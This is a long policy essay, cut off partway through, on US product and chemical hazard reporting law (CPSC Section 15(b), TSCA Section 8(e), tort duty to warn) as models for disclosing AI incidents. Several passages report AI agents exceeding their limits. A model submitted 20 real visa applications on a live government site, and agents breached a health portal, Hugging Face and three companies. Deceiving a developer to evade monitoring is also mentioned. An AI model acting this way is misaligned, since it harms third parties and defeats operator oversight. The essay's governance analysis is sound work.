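# Mandatory hazard reporting to regulators as a model for AI disclosure

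## Telling an agency and telling the public: two different duties

Mandatory hazard reporting is a legal duty on companies to tell a government agency when they learn that something they sell may be dangerous. In the United States, Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act places this duty on firms that make or sell consumer products. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act does the same for chemicals, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules for medicines and medical devices. An older body of law requires companies to warn the people their products could hurt. Governments and AI developers now face the question of whom a company must tell when it learns that its AI system may be dangerous, and both duties are relevant to it.

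For now, American developers largely decide for themselves whether to disclose incidents. No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that one of its AI agents has broken out of its limits, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by browsing websites or running code. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require some reports, but only for fairly narrow classes of event. In October 2026 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The announcement named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan,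 2026).

### The duty to warn

Tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them, includes a duty to warn. The U.S. Supreme Court restated the basic rule in an asbestos case, *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). A manufacturer must warn when it knows, or has reason to know, that its product is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and has no reason to think that users will realize this. Distributors and sellers can also owe this duty, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025), a standard jury instruction. It cites a ruling that the duty to warn about a product extends beyond expected users to people "endangered by its probable use". For a prescription drug, the company warns the doctor. Another jury instruction, New Jersey Courts' *Failure to Warn/Instruct* (2000), judges a warning by what a reasonably prudent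 manufacturer would have told the product's intended users. The warning can use words, symbols or pictures, but it must convey the essential information to those users, given what they already know.

Enforcement comes through lawsuits after an injury. In California, the plaintiff has to prove that she was harmed and that the missing warning was a substantial factor in causing the harm. New Jersey Courts tell judges to presume that a plaintiff would have followed a warning, unless the company produces evidence that she would not have. The scheme depends on people reading the warning and changing their behavior.

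Companies often learn of a danger only after the sale, and an AI developer whose model is already in use is likely to be in the same position. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire considered such a case in *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), which involved a golf car made by Textron. In July 2003, a lawyer wrote to Textron for the family of someone who had died after falling off the back of one of its cars. The family wanted a warning there, where a passenger would see it. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently did not pass the information on inside the company. Three years later, Roderick Jenks fell from the back of another Textron car and was seriously injured. Textron began putting warnings on the back in 2008. In 2012, nearly nine years after the letter, the court let the plaintiffs present evidence at trial that the company should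 have warned owners after the sale.

The court relied on section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law. Under that section a seller owes a warning after the sale if four conditions hold:

- The seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, and can assume that they are unaware of the risk.
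- A warning can effectively reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

On the plaintiffs' evidence, Textron could easily identify whom to warn, because it knew which dealer owned the car. The company argued that Jenks and the speedway that had leased the car already knew the risk of riding on the back. The court was not persuaded, partly because people often rode there, and held that a reasonable seller could have assumed a warning was necessary. An AI developer will often find the second and third conditions much harder to meet.

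### Notice to an agency

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to report to it within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information, such as evidence of a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury. A company must report even if it has heard of no harm to anyone. If it cannot tell whether its information is reportable, it may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, the agency presumes that the company knows what a diligent investigation would have found.

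The debate about AI often uses two terms for parts of this arrangement. The trigger is the knowledge or event that starts a duty to report. Under CPSC rules, a company triggers the duty when it receives reportable information. The reporting clock is the time a company has to report after the trigger.

CPSC staff evaluate each report and work out with the company whether the product needs a recall or some other correction. Many reports lead to no correction, because staff conclude that the defect does not create a substantial hazard. The Commission generally may not publish a report unless it has filed a legal complaint about the product, reached a settlement, or published a health or safety finding, or unless the manufacturer consents. So a company can do everything the agency asks while its customers hear nothing, at least for a time. A company that has warned every customer must still report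 to the CPSC, unless it actually knows that another responsible firm has already given the agency adequate information.

With the CPSC's rules as the example of agency notice, the two duties compare as follows.

| | Warning under tort law | Notice to an agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addressee | Users and others whom the product foreseeably endangers | The agency |
| Trigger | The company knows, or should know, of a danger that users will not realize | The company obtains information about a reportable defect, risk or breach of a safety rule |
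| Reporting clock | No fixed time; a jury later judges whether the company acted reasonably | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days of investigation if the company is unsure |
| What the recipient can do | Avoid the product or use it carefully | Evaluate the danger and seek a recall or other correction |
| Sanction for silence | Damages, if an injured person sues and proves the case | Civil or criminal penalties, even if nobody suffered an injury |

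I would not read the table as a ranking. A warning can reach users the day the company sends it, whereas an agency has to evaluate a report before it can do anything useful. But an agency can press for a change to the product, while users who read a warning can change only their own conduct.

### Hazards, incidents and near misses

Much of the dispute over AI reporting is about how early the duty to report should begin, which could be at a hazard, a near miss, or an incident. A hazard is a property of a product or system that could cause harm, whether or not it has done so yet. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An incident is an event in which harm occurred or a safeguard failed.

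If the fan in an electric heater can jam and make the casing overheat, every heater of that design has the hazard, including those still in their boxes. A jam that sets the curtains on fire is an incident. If the owner switches the heater off in time, the jam is a near miss. A manufacturer's duty to report to the CPSC can begin with the hazard, as soon as the manufacturer has information that the fan can jam. The owner who switched the heater off was not harmed, so they have no claim for failure to warn, however long the manufacturer has known about the fan.

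One AI example is a test that the developer Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. According to Hoefer, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. The hazard was that the model was inclined to look for the real form and the test setup let it reach the live internet. The submissions were an incident because the limits of the test had failed. If a network filter had stopped the model at its first attempt to submit, the episode would have been a near miss.

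Not everyone would classify the visa applications this way, and the official definitions conflict. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, reserves "incident" for events that lead to actual harm and counts near misses as hazards. By that definition, the visa applications are probably a hazard, since it is hard to identify anyone they harmed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) separates a hazard, which is a condition inside the system, from a situation, which is the same condition once exposed to the outside world. Incidents are a third category, which includes near misses as well as events that did harm.

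US federal guidance takes a third approach, based on control. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary document from the federal standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies (NSA and CISA), defines a control incident as, roughly, a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. The action counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. The visa episode qualifies if 20 filings on a government website are "significant", as they seem to be.

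These differences matter because a definition often determines when a company must report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. California's "critical safety incident" mostly requires harm too, but it also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk. Neither law requires a company to report merely because it has found a hazard, which is when the duty under the CPSC's rule begins.

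Sidhu and colleagues also ask when a single incident begins and ends, and whether repeats of the same failure count once or many times. The visa applications show how the answers affect the reporting clock. If the clock ran from the first event, it would have started in May. If it ran from the company's knowledge, it would have started whenever Anthropic noticed, which gives a company a reason not to look for incidents. One answer is the CPSC's presumption that a company knows what a diligent investigation would have found, though this assumes the company had some reason to start investigating.

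### Why AI strains the duty to warn

In a 1991 asbestos case, the California Supreme Court explained that warnings let consumers avoid a product altogether or escape the danger through careful use (quoted by Trellis, a legal research service). In the Navy case, the U.S. Supreme Court identified a specific precaution, saying that workers who knew about the asbestos could presumably have worn respiratory masks.

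The AI cases of 2026 look different because the victims were not using the systems that attacked them. Fischer and Presta report that an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test run. OpenAI agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the victims may have been customers of OpenAI or Google for other purposes, but that had nothing to do with the danger. A label with a general warning that AI agents sometimes attack other people's computers would have given the operator of a health portal very little to act on beyond ordinary security advice.

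Tort law probably reaches far enough to cover bystanders. A company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as the legal affairs publication Lawfare explains in an article on the companies that train the most capable AI models. A hacked bystander may well be able to sue for negligence, but a warning in advance does such a person little good. The *Restatement*'s conditions reflect this, since they include whether the seller can identify the people at risk and whether those people can act on the information. Before an agent breaks out, its developer usually has no idea whose computers it will reach.

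In the Navy case, the Supreme Court refused to make manufacturers warn of every foreseeable combination of their product with someone else's, partly because users would get too many warnings. General-purpose AI models raise the same problem, because people can combine them with almost any software for almost any task. If a developer tried to list every resulting danger, hardly anyone would read the list.

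Warnings can still be useful for AI. Someone who knows that a chatbot sometimes invents drug doses can check the dose. After an incident, the developer may know whose system its agent entered and can warn the owner, who can then fix the vulnerability and look for damage. In the Australian case, OpenAI waited a month before telling the government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA treats coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public as three separate practices, which seems right because the three audiences have little in common.

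### Three positions on AI

Supporters of agency notice want developers to report dangers to a government body. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes adverse-event systems of this kind, in which reporting is typically mandatory for businesses and optional for the public. Supporters of public warning want developers to tell the people at risk. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, the legal scholar Anat Lior (2026) argues that AI firms should have a duty to protect or warn users. Supporters of protected voluntary reporting would spare companies some or all penalties for what they disclose. Their reasoning, which Wei and Heim set out, is that the prospect of a fine can deter a company from coming forward.

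## Consumer products: Section 15(b) and its penalties

Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, which dates from 1972, states the reporting duty in a few lines. Most of the practical detail comes from CPSC's *Substantial Product Hazard Reports*, a regulation explaining how the agency interprets the duty.

### Who must report, and about what

Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers all have a duty to report, but distributors and retailers can comply more easily, for example by writing to the manufacturer about the problem and sending the agency a copy. They can still face large penalties if they don't report. The retailer BJ's Wholesale Club agreed to pay $9 million to settle charges that it had failed to report a problem with portable air conditioners, although another company had imported them, according to Mondaq's *When Silence Speaks*.

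The Act applies less clearly to a company that stores and ships other sellers' goods. According to CPSC, a federal court in Maryland ruled against Amazon in November 2026 in a case centered on this question. A similar question would come up for AI, where one company often trains a model and another builds a product on it.

The U.S. Code lists four triggers. A company must report once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product:

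- breaks a consumer product safety rule, or a voluntary standard that CPSC has relied on instead of writing a rule;
- breaks any other rule, standard or ban that CPSC enforces;
- has a defect that might amount to a "substantial product hazard"; or
- exposes people to an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury.

A company can usually test whether a product complies with a written rule. Deciding whether it has a defect or poses an unreasonable risk takes more judgment. An AI version of the law would probably depend heavily on that judgment, because AI models are still subject to few detailed technical rules.

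The regulation starts from the dictionary definition of "defect", which is a fault, flaw or irregularity that causes weakness or failure. A product can have a defect even if the factory made it exactly as designed. One of the regulation's examples is a kite made of conductive material, which could electrocute someone if it caught on a power line. Another is a power tool sold without adequate instructions, which is defective even if nobody has reported an injury.

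A sharp knife is not defective, because the sharpness that makes it dangerous also makes it useful, and the usefulness outweighs the risk. CPSC also considers how obvious the risk is, whether warnings reduce it, and whether the company could have foreseen misuse. AI models that find security flaws raise a harder version of the same problem. A model that can help a company secure its network can also help someone break in.

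A defect creates a substantial product hazard if it creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. The statute lists three factors that can make the risk substantial: the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products sold, and the severity of the risk. The list is open because it ends with "or otherwise". Any one factor can be enough, so even a single defective product can create a substantial product hazard if the possible injury is serious or likely. A few defective products with little potential to hurt anyone ordinarily do not. The company only has to ask whether the defect *could* create such a hazard, and CPSC decides whether it does.

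To judge whether a risk is unreasonable, a company weighs the product's usefulness against the severity and likelihood of injury, and considers whether a safer design is feasible. CPSC interprets "serious injury" broadly and presumes that it includes fractures, concussions, cuts that need stitches, and injuries that keep someone off work or out of school for more than a day.

### How much a company has to know

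The phrase "reasonably supports the conclusion" sets a standard well below proof. According to CPSC, the duty to report can arise with the first information a company receives about a potential hazard, and the company should not wait for complete or accurate estimates of the risk.

The regulation lists the kinds of information that a company should study. They include:

- complaints from consumers, and claims or lawsuits over injuries
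- results from independent testing laboratories
- engineering, production and quality-control data
- requests from other firms to return a product
- safety-related changes that the company has made to its own design or production

Relevant information from other countries also counts. The item about design changes has mattered in several cases. A company that alters a part to make it safer has presumably noticed a problem with the old one, and will have records of the change.

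A company can file a report and, in the same document, deny that the information shows any defect or unreasonable risk. This removes one reason to hold off on reporting while engineers are still arguing about the cause. CPSC staff advise companies, "when in doubt, report."

### The reporting clock

The 24-hour limit is only the last part of the reporting clock. In a case where the facts are unclear at first, the steps are:

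1. *The information moves up the company.* CPSC treats the company as having the information once it reaches an employee who can appreciate its significance. In ordinary circumstances, the agency considers five days the longest reasonable time for it to reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting.
2. *The company investigates.* It has up to 10 days, unless it can show that a longer period is reasonable.
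3. *The company reports.* It has 24 hours from the point at which it has reportable information, even if that point comes in the middle of the investigation.

Weekends and holidays do not count. If a complaint reaches an engineer on a Monday and the company can use each period in full, its report would be due on a Tuesday, a little over three weeks later. If the first complaint makes the hazard clear, the company has far less time.

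These rules make it hard for a company to delay its duty to report by keeping bad news from its managers. Under a rule like CPSC's, the letter that reached Textron's assistant general counsel in the golf car case would have counted as the company's knowledge. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a log entry, read by an engineer, showing that an agent has left its test environment.

### What happens after a report

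The first report can be brief. It identifies the product, the manufacturer, the possible defect and the risk of injury. The company can make this report by any means but must confirm it in writing within 48 hours. The company then files a full report that gives the number of units made and where they are now, attaches or summarizes complaints, and describes any design changes.

The full report must also include a chronology that begins with the first information that led to it. The chronology gives the agency what it needs to investigate the hazard, but it also shows how long the company waited, which may discourage a company that is already late from reporting at all. The regulation offers a modest incentive to report, because staff look favorably on prompt reporting when they decide whether to recommend a company's plan for fixing the problem.

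Staff then make a preliminary determination of whether the product presents a substantial hazard. If they find none, they can tell the company that it has met its obligation. If they find one, they can negotiate a corrective action plan, in which the company sets out how it will notify the public and whether it will repair the product, replace it or refund the price. The plan is not legally binding.

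CPSC also has a Fast Track program for companies that are ready to recall a product quickly. A company that uses it can start the recall without waiting for staff to make a preliminary determination.

If a company refuses to act, the Commission can hold a hearing and issue an order. Under the U.S. Code, the order can require the company to stop distributing the product, announce the defect publicly and write to every buyer it knows of. It can also require a repair, replacement or refund. Since 2008 the Commission, rather than the company, has chosen among those three remedies. A report to the agency can therefore lead to a public warning, although Section 6(b) of the Act generally keeps the original report confidential.

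### Civil and criminal penalties

A company that reports late faces a civil penalty if it broke the law "knowingly". The term covers both actual knowledge and the knowledge that a reasonable person would have had after taking due care. A company can therefore be penalized for failing to report a hazard that none of its managers had recognized.

The maximum civil penalty is $120,000 for each violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations. CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) set these caps from January 2022, up from $110,000 and $16.025 million. At $120,000 each, 143 related violations reach the series cap.

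The U.S. Code requires a new schedule of inflation-adjusted caps every five years. The next one was due by December 1, 2026, for violations after January 1, 2027. The $17.15 million cap will continue to apply to any series of violations that took place from 2022 to 2026. Peloton's $19.065 million penalty in 2023 was above that cap, but it also covered the distribution of recalled treadmills, according to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023).

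The agency has discretion over penalties below the caps. Peter Feldman, its acting chairman, wants them to reflect the gravity of the violation, the risk to consumers, and the company's size, sophistication, and record. *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (Feldman, 2026) describes this as a return to a coherent system "after years of inconsistency".

Some members of Congress think the caps are too low. A Senate bill would abolish the cap on a series of violations and raise the cap for each violation to $250,000 (Office of Senator Peter Welch, *Consumer Advocacy and Protection (CAP) Act of 2026*, 2026). Two House members introduced a companion bill on November 20, 2026, arguing that current penalties do not discourage companies from breaking the law (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Mullin Introduce Legislation to Enhance Consumer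 Protection, Hold Mega-Corporations Accountable*, 2026).

A company commits a crime if its failure to report is willful as well as knowing. Prosecutors have seldom brought such charges against companies.

### Shimano's cranksets, 2013 to 2026

Shimano, a Japanese manufacturer of bicycle parts, made several crankset models with parts bonded together. A crankset connects a bicycle's pedals to its chain, and the bonded parts could separate and break while someone was riding. CPSC's *Proposed Settlement Agreement, Stipulation, Order and Judgment, etc.; Shimano, Inc* (2026) sets out the charges, and Davidson's *Shimano to pay $11.5m penalty for failing to report crankset hazard* gives the details of the lawsuit and the global recall.

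- **2012:** The cranksets go on sale in the United States. About 680,000 reach the country by 2023.
- **2013 to 2022:** Shimano receives thousands of warranty claims. It also receives dozens of reports of injuries around the world, including broken bones. Over the same period it makes nine rounds of manufacturing and design changes, with more than 25 individual changes, to make the parts less likely to separate.
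- **September 21, 2023:** CPSC and Shimano announce a recall. The announcement mentions at least 4,519 cases of separation and six injuries. Shimano offers free inspections, and replaces any crankset that fails.
- **After the US recall:** The recall becomes global and affects a reported 2.8 million cranksets. Shimano sets aside 17.6 billion yen, about $119 million, to cover the costs.
- **October 2023:** A class-action lawsuit over the recall begins in the United States. The parties reach a preliminary settlement in July 2025, which the court later approves.
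- **March 2026:** Shimano agrees to pay an $11.5 million penalty for late reporting, without admitting the charges. The Commission provisionally accepts the settlement on March 12.

The settlement does not give a date by which Shimano should have reported. A single warranty claim in 2013 might have meant very little, since parts break. But the regulation directs companies to evaluate complaints, injury claims and safety-related design changes, and Shimano had all three over the following years. Its efforts to keep the parts from separating are probably the strongest evidence that it understood the danger. They also show that it was trying to fix the problem, which a company may sincerely regard as the responsible thing to do. Section 15(b) requires a report anyway, because owners were still riding on the older cranksets.

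An AI developer could easily end up in the same position. It might find that a model tends to evade its limits, retrain the model several times, and see the problem become rarer without disappearing. Under a rule like Section 15(b), the retraining would count as evidence that the developer knew of the hazard.

The settlement also requires Shimano to track safety claims from inside and outside the United States, give employees a confidential way to raise concerns, and audit its compliance every year. Shimano must send CPSC sworn reports on these measures for three years. The company says no consumer has reported an injury since the inspection program began.

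### Other late reports

The main issue in the Clorox case was how certain a company must be about a hazard before it has to report it. In early 2019 the company's microbiologists wrote a report on bacteria in storage tanks and finished bottles of Pine-Sol, a household cleaner, and described the contamination as "possibly a Pseudomonad". That group includes *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which can cause serious infections in people with weak immune systems. Clorox later heard from stores and a distributor about cloudy products. It told the agency in September 2022 and announced a recall the next month. In January 2026 it agreed to a $14.15 million penalty, according to CPSC's *Proposed Settlement Agreement, Stipulation, Order and Judgement, etc.; The Clorox Company* (2026).

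Clorox did not admit the charges. It says it reported promptly once it had identified *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. CPSC staff argue that the company already had enough information to report before then. The staff's position seems closer to the regulation, under which companies should not wait for certainty, but the case settled, so no court decided the point. AI developers would face the same argument whenever an early test suggested a dangerous behavior that nobody had yet confirmed.

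In August 2026 Johnson Health Tech Trading, which sells Horizon treadmills, agreed to pay $16.875 million, just short of the cap. Between March 2018 and October 2022 it received at least 874 reports of treadmills that suddenly sped up, slowed down or stopped, according to CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026). At least 71 of the reports involved injuries. The company changed its production twice in 2021, but incidents continued, and it did not recall the treadmills until October 2022.

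Related Johnson companies had paid penalties for similar failures before. CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Co. and Horizon Fitness Inc. to Pay $500,000 Penalty* concerned problems with treadmill control panels, and its *Johnson Health Tech Agrees to Pay $3 Million Civil Penalty* (2015) concerned other exercise machines. This time the agency also required a permanent product-safety official, who will supervise compliance and recommend when to report. Feldman says that CPSC seeks such measures when fines alone are not enough to correct a company's failures.

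Royal Sovereign, an appliance importer in New Jersey, also faced criminal charges. Between 2008 and 2014 it sold more than 33,000 portable air conditioners with a motor that could short-circuit and start a fire. The recall came in December 2021. The Department of Justice's *New Jersey Company Sentenced for Failing to Report Dangerously Defective Air Conditioners* links the machines to more than 40 fires and one death.

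In August 2025 Royal Sovereign pleaded guilty to one count of knowingly and willfully failing to report. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), this was only the second criminal resolution by a company under the Act. Royal Sovereign also accepted a $16.025 million civil penalty, the maximum under the older caps, but WRNJ Radio reported that the government suspended all except $100,000 of it because the company could not pay. In April 2026 a judge added an $8 million criminal fine and about $396,000 in restitution.

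The government may never collect much of that fine. Royal Sovereign had already closed when it pleaded guilty, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Royal Sovereign International, Inc*. BJ's, which sold some of the same air conditioners, agreed to pay 90 times as much in civil penalties as the importer actually had to pay. A large penalty has little effect on a company with no money left, and some small AI developers might be in that position after a serious incident.

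Individuals can also be prosecuted, even if their company has closed. In 2023 a federal jury convicted two executives of failing to report a fire hazard to CPSC. Their companies had sold dehumidifiers, made by the Chinese manufacturer Gree, that could catch fire.

Stanley Black & Decker is fighting its case in court. The government sued the company in December 2025, alleging that it had knowingly delayed reports about utility bars and miter saws, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Files Complaint Against Stanley Black & Decker, Inc*. The government also wants a permanent injunction. By April 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether a 2015 consent decree had made that request unnecessary, Law360's *United States of America v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc* reports.

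### How many companies pay

CPSC penalizes only a handful of companies a year. It reached five settlements in fiscal 2014, with an average penalty of $1.5 million, and eight in fiscal 2015 by that August, according to Product Safety Letter's *CPSC FY2015 Civil Penalty Average Rises to $2.3 Million* (2015). It reached only two in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Shimano, Inc. and Shimano North America Holding, Inc. Agree to Settle CPSC* (2026). In fiscal 2026, which ended in September, it reached at least three, with Clorox, Shimano and Johnson.

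The penalties have become much larger. Those three penalties averaged about $14.2 million, more than nine times the 2014 average. Beveridge & Diamond's *CPSC Compliance*, another law firm's guide, reports at least five late-reporting penalties above $15 million since 2023.

The penalty announcements don't show how common late reporting is, because they give neither the number of reports CPSC receives each year nor the number that are late. They also leave out companies that never reported a hazard and weren't caught. The cases that end in large penalties are probably among the worst, so the delays of several years at Clorox, Johnson and Shimano may not be typical.

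## Chemicals: Section 8(e) notices and their penalties

Congress wrote Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act after witnesses accused chemical companies of keeping evidence of cancer from the government. The evidence concerned vinyl chloride and BCME, an industrial chemical that had caused fatal lung cancer in workers, according to the Environmental Appeals Board's *In re Elementis Chromium, Inc* (2015). The board hears appeals within the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the Act.

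The duty took effect in January 1977 and arises from what a company knows, so a company may have to report the results of a rat study even if there has been no accident and nobody has fallen ill. The companies in the last section mostly learned of hazards from complaints and broken parts, whereas chemical companies often learn of them from studies that they or their trade groups have paid for. AI developers similarly learn about many dangers by testing their own models.

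### What a company must report

The duty takes up one sentence of the U.S. Code. Anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical commercially must "immediately inform" EPA when they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The only exception is for a person who actually knows that EPA has already been "adequately informed".

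EPA's 2003 guidance defines a substantial risk as one that causes considerable concern because of how serious the effect is and how likely it is to happen. For cancer, birth defects, genetic mutations, death and long-lasting incapacity, a company should give little weight to how many people are exposed to the chemical. EPA assumes that some are if the chemical is on the market. Less serious effects and most environmental ones count only if there is significant exposure or the potential for it.

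For acute poisoning, EPA offers a numerical guide based on the LD50, the dose that kills half of the test animals. According to EPA's question-and-answer page, *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a chemical is reportable regardless of exposure if its LD50 by mouth is below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. If the LD50 is between 50 and 500 milligrams, the company has to consider exposure. If it is above 500, the company does not need to report. An AI rule could use test scores in the same way, if developers and regulators could agree on the tests.

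A company may not count a chemical's economic or social benefits when it decides whether the risk is substantial, but the CPSC does consider a product's usefulness. Under EPA's approach, the developer of a model that finds security flaws would report how well the model can break into networks and let the agency weigh that against the benefits. This would simplify the company's decision, though the agency would probably receive more reports about useful products.

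### Evidence short of proof

Like the CPSC, EPA tells companies not to wait for conclusive evidence. The information should "reliably ascribe the effect to the chemical", but it doesn't have to establish how large the risk is. Preliminary results and animal results both count, and a company should not withhold animal results because it doubts they apply to people.

Suppose a company is running a two-year rat study. Halfway through, its scientists examine some of the animals and find a statistically significant increase in benign tumors. The company must tell EPA then, without waiting another year for the final results, partly because benign tumors can become malignant.

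Evidence from outside the laboratory can also be enough to require a notice. A company should report a single case of cancer in a person if the evidence strongly implicates one chemical or a few. Weaker signs can justify a report when combined. EPA gives the example of a group of workers who feel dizzy after exposure to a chemical, together with early experiments that point to neurological problems.

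### The clock and the exceptions

Until 2003, EPA interpreted "immediately" as 15 working days. It now allows 30 calendar days. One reason for the change was a federal paperwork law that normally requires agencies to give people at least 30 days to respond in writing. EPA estimates that a first notice takes an average of 27 hours to prepare.

As under the CPSC's rules, the reporting period starts when the information reaches someone at the company who can understand its significance, but EPA allows no extra days for the news to reach senior management. If a finding takes three weeks to reach a company's lawyers, they have nine days left to report it.

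A company must report an emergency, such as a large spill that threatens lives, by phone as soon as it knows. EPA's pages give conflicting deadlines for reporting contamination that is not an emergency. *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice* gives 90 days, but the page of common questions gives 30.

A company does not have to tell EPA what the agency can be expected to know. The guidance exempts information obtained entirely from EPA's own studies, other federal agencies' publications, scientific journals or the American news media. It also exempts information that the company will send to EPA in time under another rule. The last important exemption, which decided the Elementis case below, is for information that corroborates a well-established serious effect.

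Section 8(e) does not cover independent laboratories and consultants, even if they know of a danger, so the client that ordered a study has to report it. An AI law with the same limit would not reach the outside organizations that test models for developers. EPA's *Reporting Requirements*, an older page, says that a company that has stopped selling a chemical does not have to report what it learns afterwards. That exemption would be hard to justify for an AI model that people have already downloaded. Section 8(e) has no exemption, however, for small businesses or for research and development.

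Notices are also less secret than reports to the CPSC. EPA can generally publish health and safety findings even if the company has marked them confidential, though it has not always done so.

### The duty of individual employees

Section 8(e) applies to individuals as well as companies. Any officer or employee who can appreciate the significance of a finding has a personal duty to get it to EPA. If a company has no reporting procedure, a toxicologist who tells her boss about a finding still has that duty until EPA receives the information.

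A company can take over the duty by setting up an internal procedure, publicizing it to staff and actually following it. At a minimum, the procedure should:

- specify what information employees must submit
- explain how to submit it, and to whom
- describe the federal penalties for failing to report
- tell employees promptly, in writing, what the company did with their reports.

An employee who follows this procedure has met her obligation. The managers responsible for the company's reporting remain personally liable and can face civil or criminal penalties if reportable information does not reach EPA.

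If the company decides not to report a finding, it must tell the employee who submitted it. It must also tell her that she has the right to go to EPA herself and that Section 23 of the Act protects her if she does. Without this step, a finding could easily get no further than the company's internal procedure. The toxicologist would have met her legal duty by submitting it and would probably assume the company had passed it on, so she would have no reason to contact EPA. The written reply gives her a chance to disagree. It also leaves a record that the company considered the finding and decided not to report it.

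AI developers could adopt this part of the system with little change. A worrying test result may reach only a few researchers, who are often better placed than the company's lawyers to judge how serious it is.

### Daily penalties and the audit program

EPA can seek a civil penalty for each day that a company fails to report. In the early 1990s the maximum was $25,000 a day, so a company that failed to report a single study for a year could in theory face a penalty of $9.1 million.

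EPA's 1999 penalty policy set two daily rates. The full daily maximum applied only when a company's failure to report had directly disrupted the agency's ability to deal with a serious danger. In other cases, the company would pay roughly one-thirtieth of that amount per day. Unlike the CPSC's penalties, the total had no cap. EPA's interim *Consolidated Enforcement Response and Penalty Policy* (2025) now supersedes the older chemical penalty policies on the subjects it covers.

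Companies complained that such high penalties discouraged them from searching their old files, since any study they found and reported could lead to a fine. EPA (1991) responded with a one-time, voluntary Compliance Audit Program. Companies that joined agreed to search their files for studies they should have reported and to pay penalties from a schedule set in advance, with a cap on each company's total. EPA maintained that its existing guidance was sound.

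Several companies paid $1 million each. Because the penalty for each unreported study was fixed in advance, payments of that size suggest that some companies had many such studies.

The program covered less than EPA had planned. Its first phase dealt with studies of toxic effects, and a second was supposed to deal with environmental contamination. But companies deciding whether to join asked what kinds of contamination they should have been reporting, and EPA concluded that its guidance needed work. It suspended the parts on contamination in June 1991 and proposed new wording in 1993. Forty-nine companies and trade associations commented, and a common objection was that they could not tell routine releases from reportable ones.

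EPA realized that the final guidance would differ too much from the old version to apply to past conduct, so it dropped the second phase and closed the program in May 1996. It did not issue the new guidance until 2003. If an AI regulator wanted to offer reduced penalties for old, unreported test results, it would first have to decide which results developers should have reported.

### DuPont and PFOA

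DuPont began using PFOA for Teflon products in 1951 at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. PFOA does not occur naturally, and the human body takes more than four years to get rid of half of it. Over the following decades, DuPont learned of several dangers from PFOA.

In 1981, DuPont studied pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct evidence in humans that PFOA crosses the placenta. In 1987, it found that drinking water in homes near the plant exceeded the company's own PFOA guideline of 1 part per billion, and it confirmed this in 1988 and 1991. In May 1997, EPA asked DuPont, under the plant's hazardous waste permit, for known toxicological information about PFOA. DuPont replied a month later but left out the blood data from the 1981 study.

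EPA learned of the data from Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont in a class action over contaminated drinking water. He had obtained the company's documents through the case and sent copies to the agency on March 6, 2001, when the placenta study was almost 20 years old. In September 2004, he sent EPA blood results for twelve people who lived near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with an average of about 5 for the US population.

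EPA filed complaints against DuPont in July and December 2004. During negotiations, DuPont gave the agency 41 boxes of documents without conceding any duty to report them. EPA had already seen most of the material, but it found three rat studies that it believed DuPont should have reported. The case grew to eight counts, seven of them under Section 8(e).

| Count | What DuPont allegedly failed to provide | EPA's penalty calculation |
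| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The 1981 evidence that PFOA crosses the human placenta | $183.8 million at the maximum rate |
| 2 | Evidence of PFOA in drinking water in people's homes | About $1 million |
| 3 | The 1981 evidence again, which EPA had requested under the waste permit | $312,300 |
| 4 | Blood results for twelve people living near the plant | $42,250 |
| 5 | Blood results for ten more people living near the plant | The full rate for one day, then one-thirtieth for each later day |
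| 6–8 | Three rat studies from 1997 | About $4.5 million in total |

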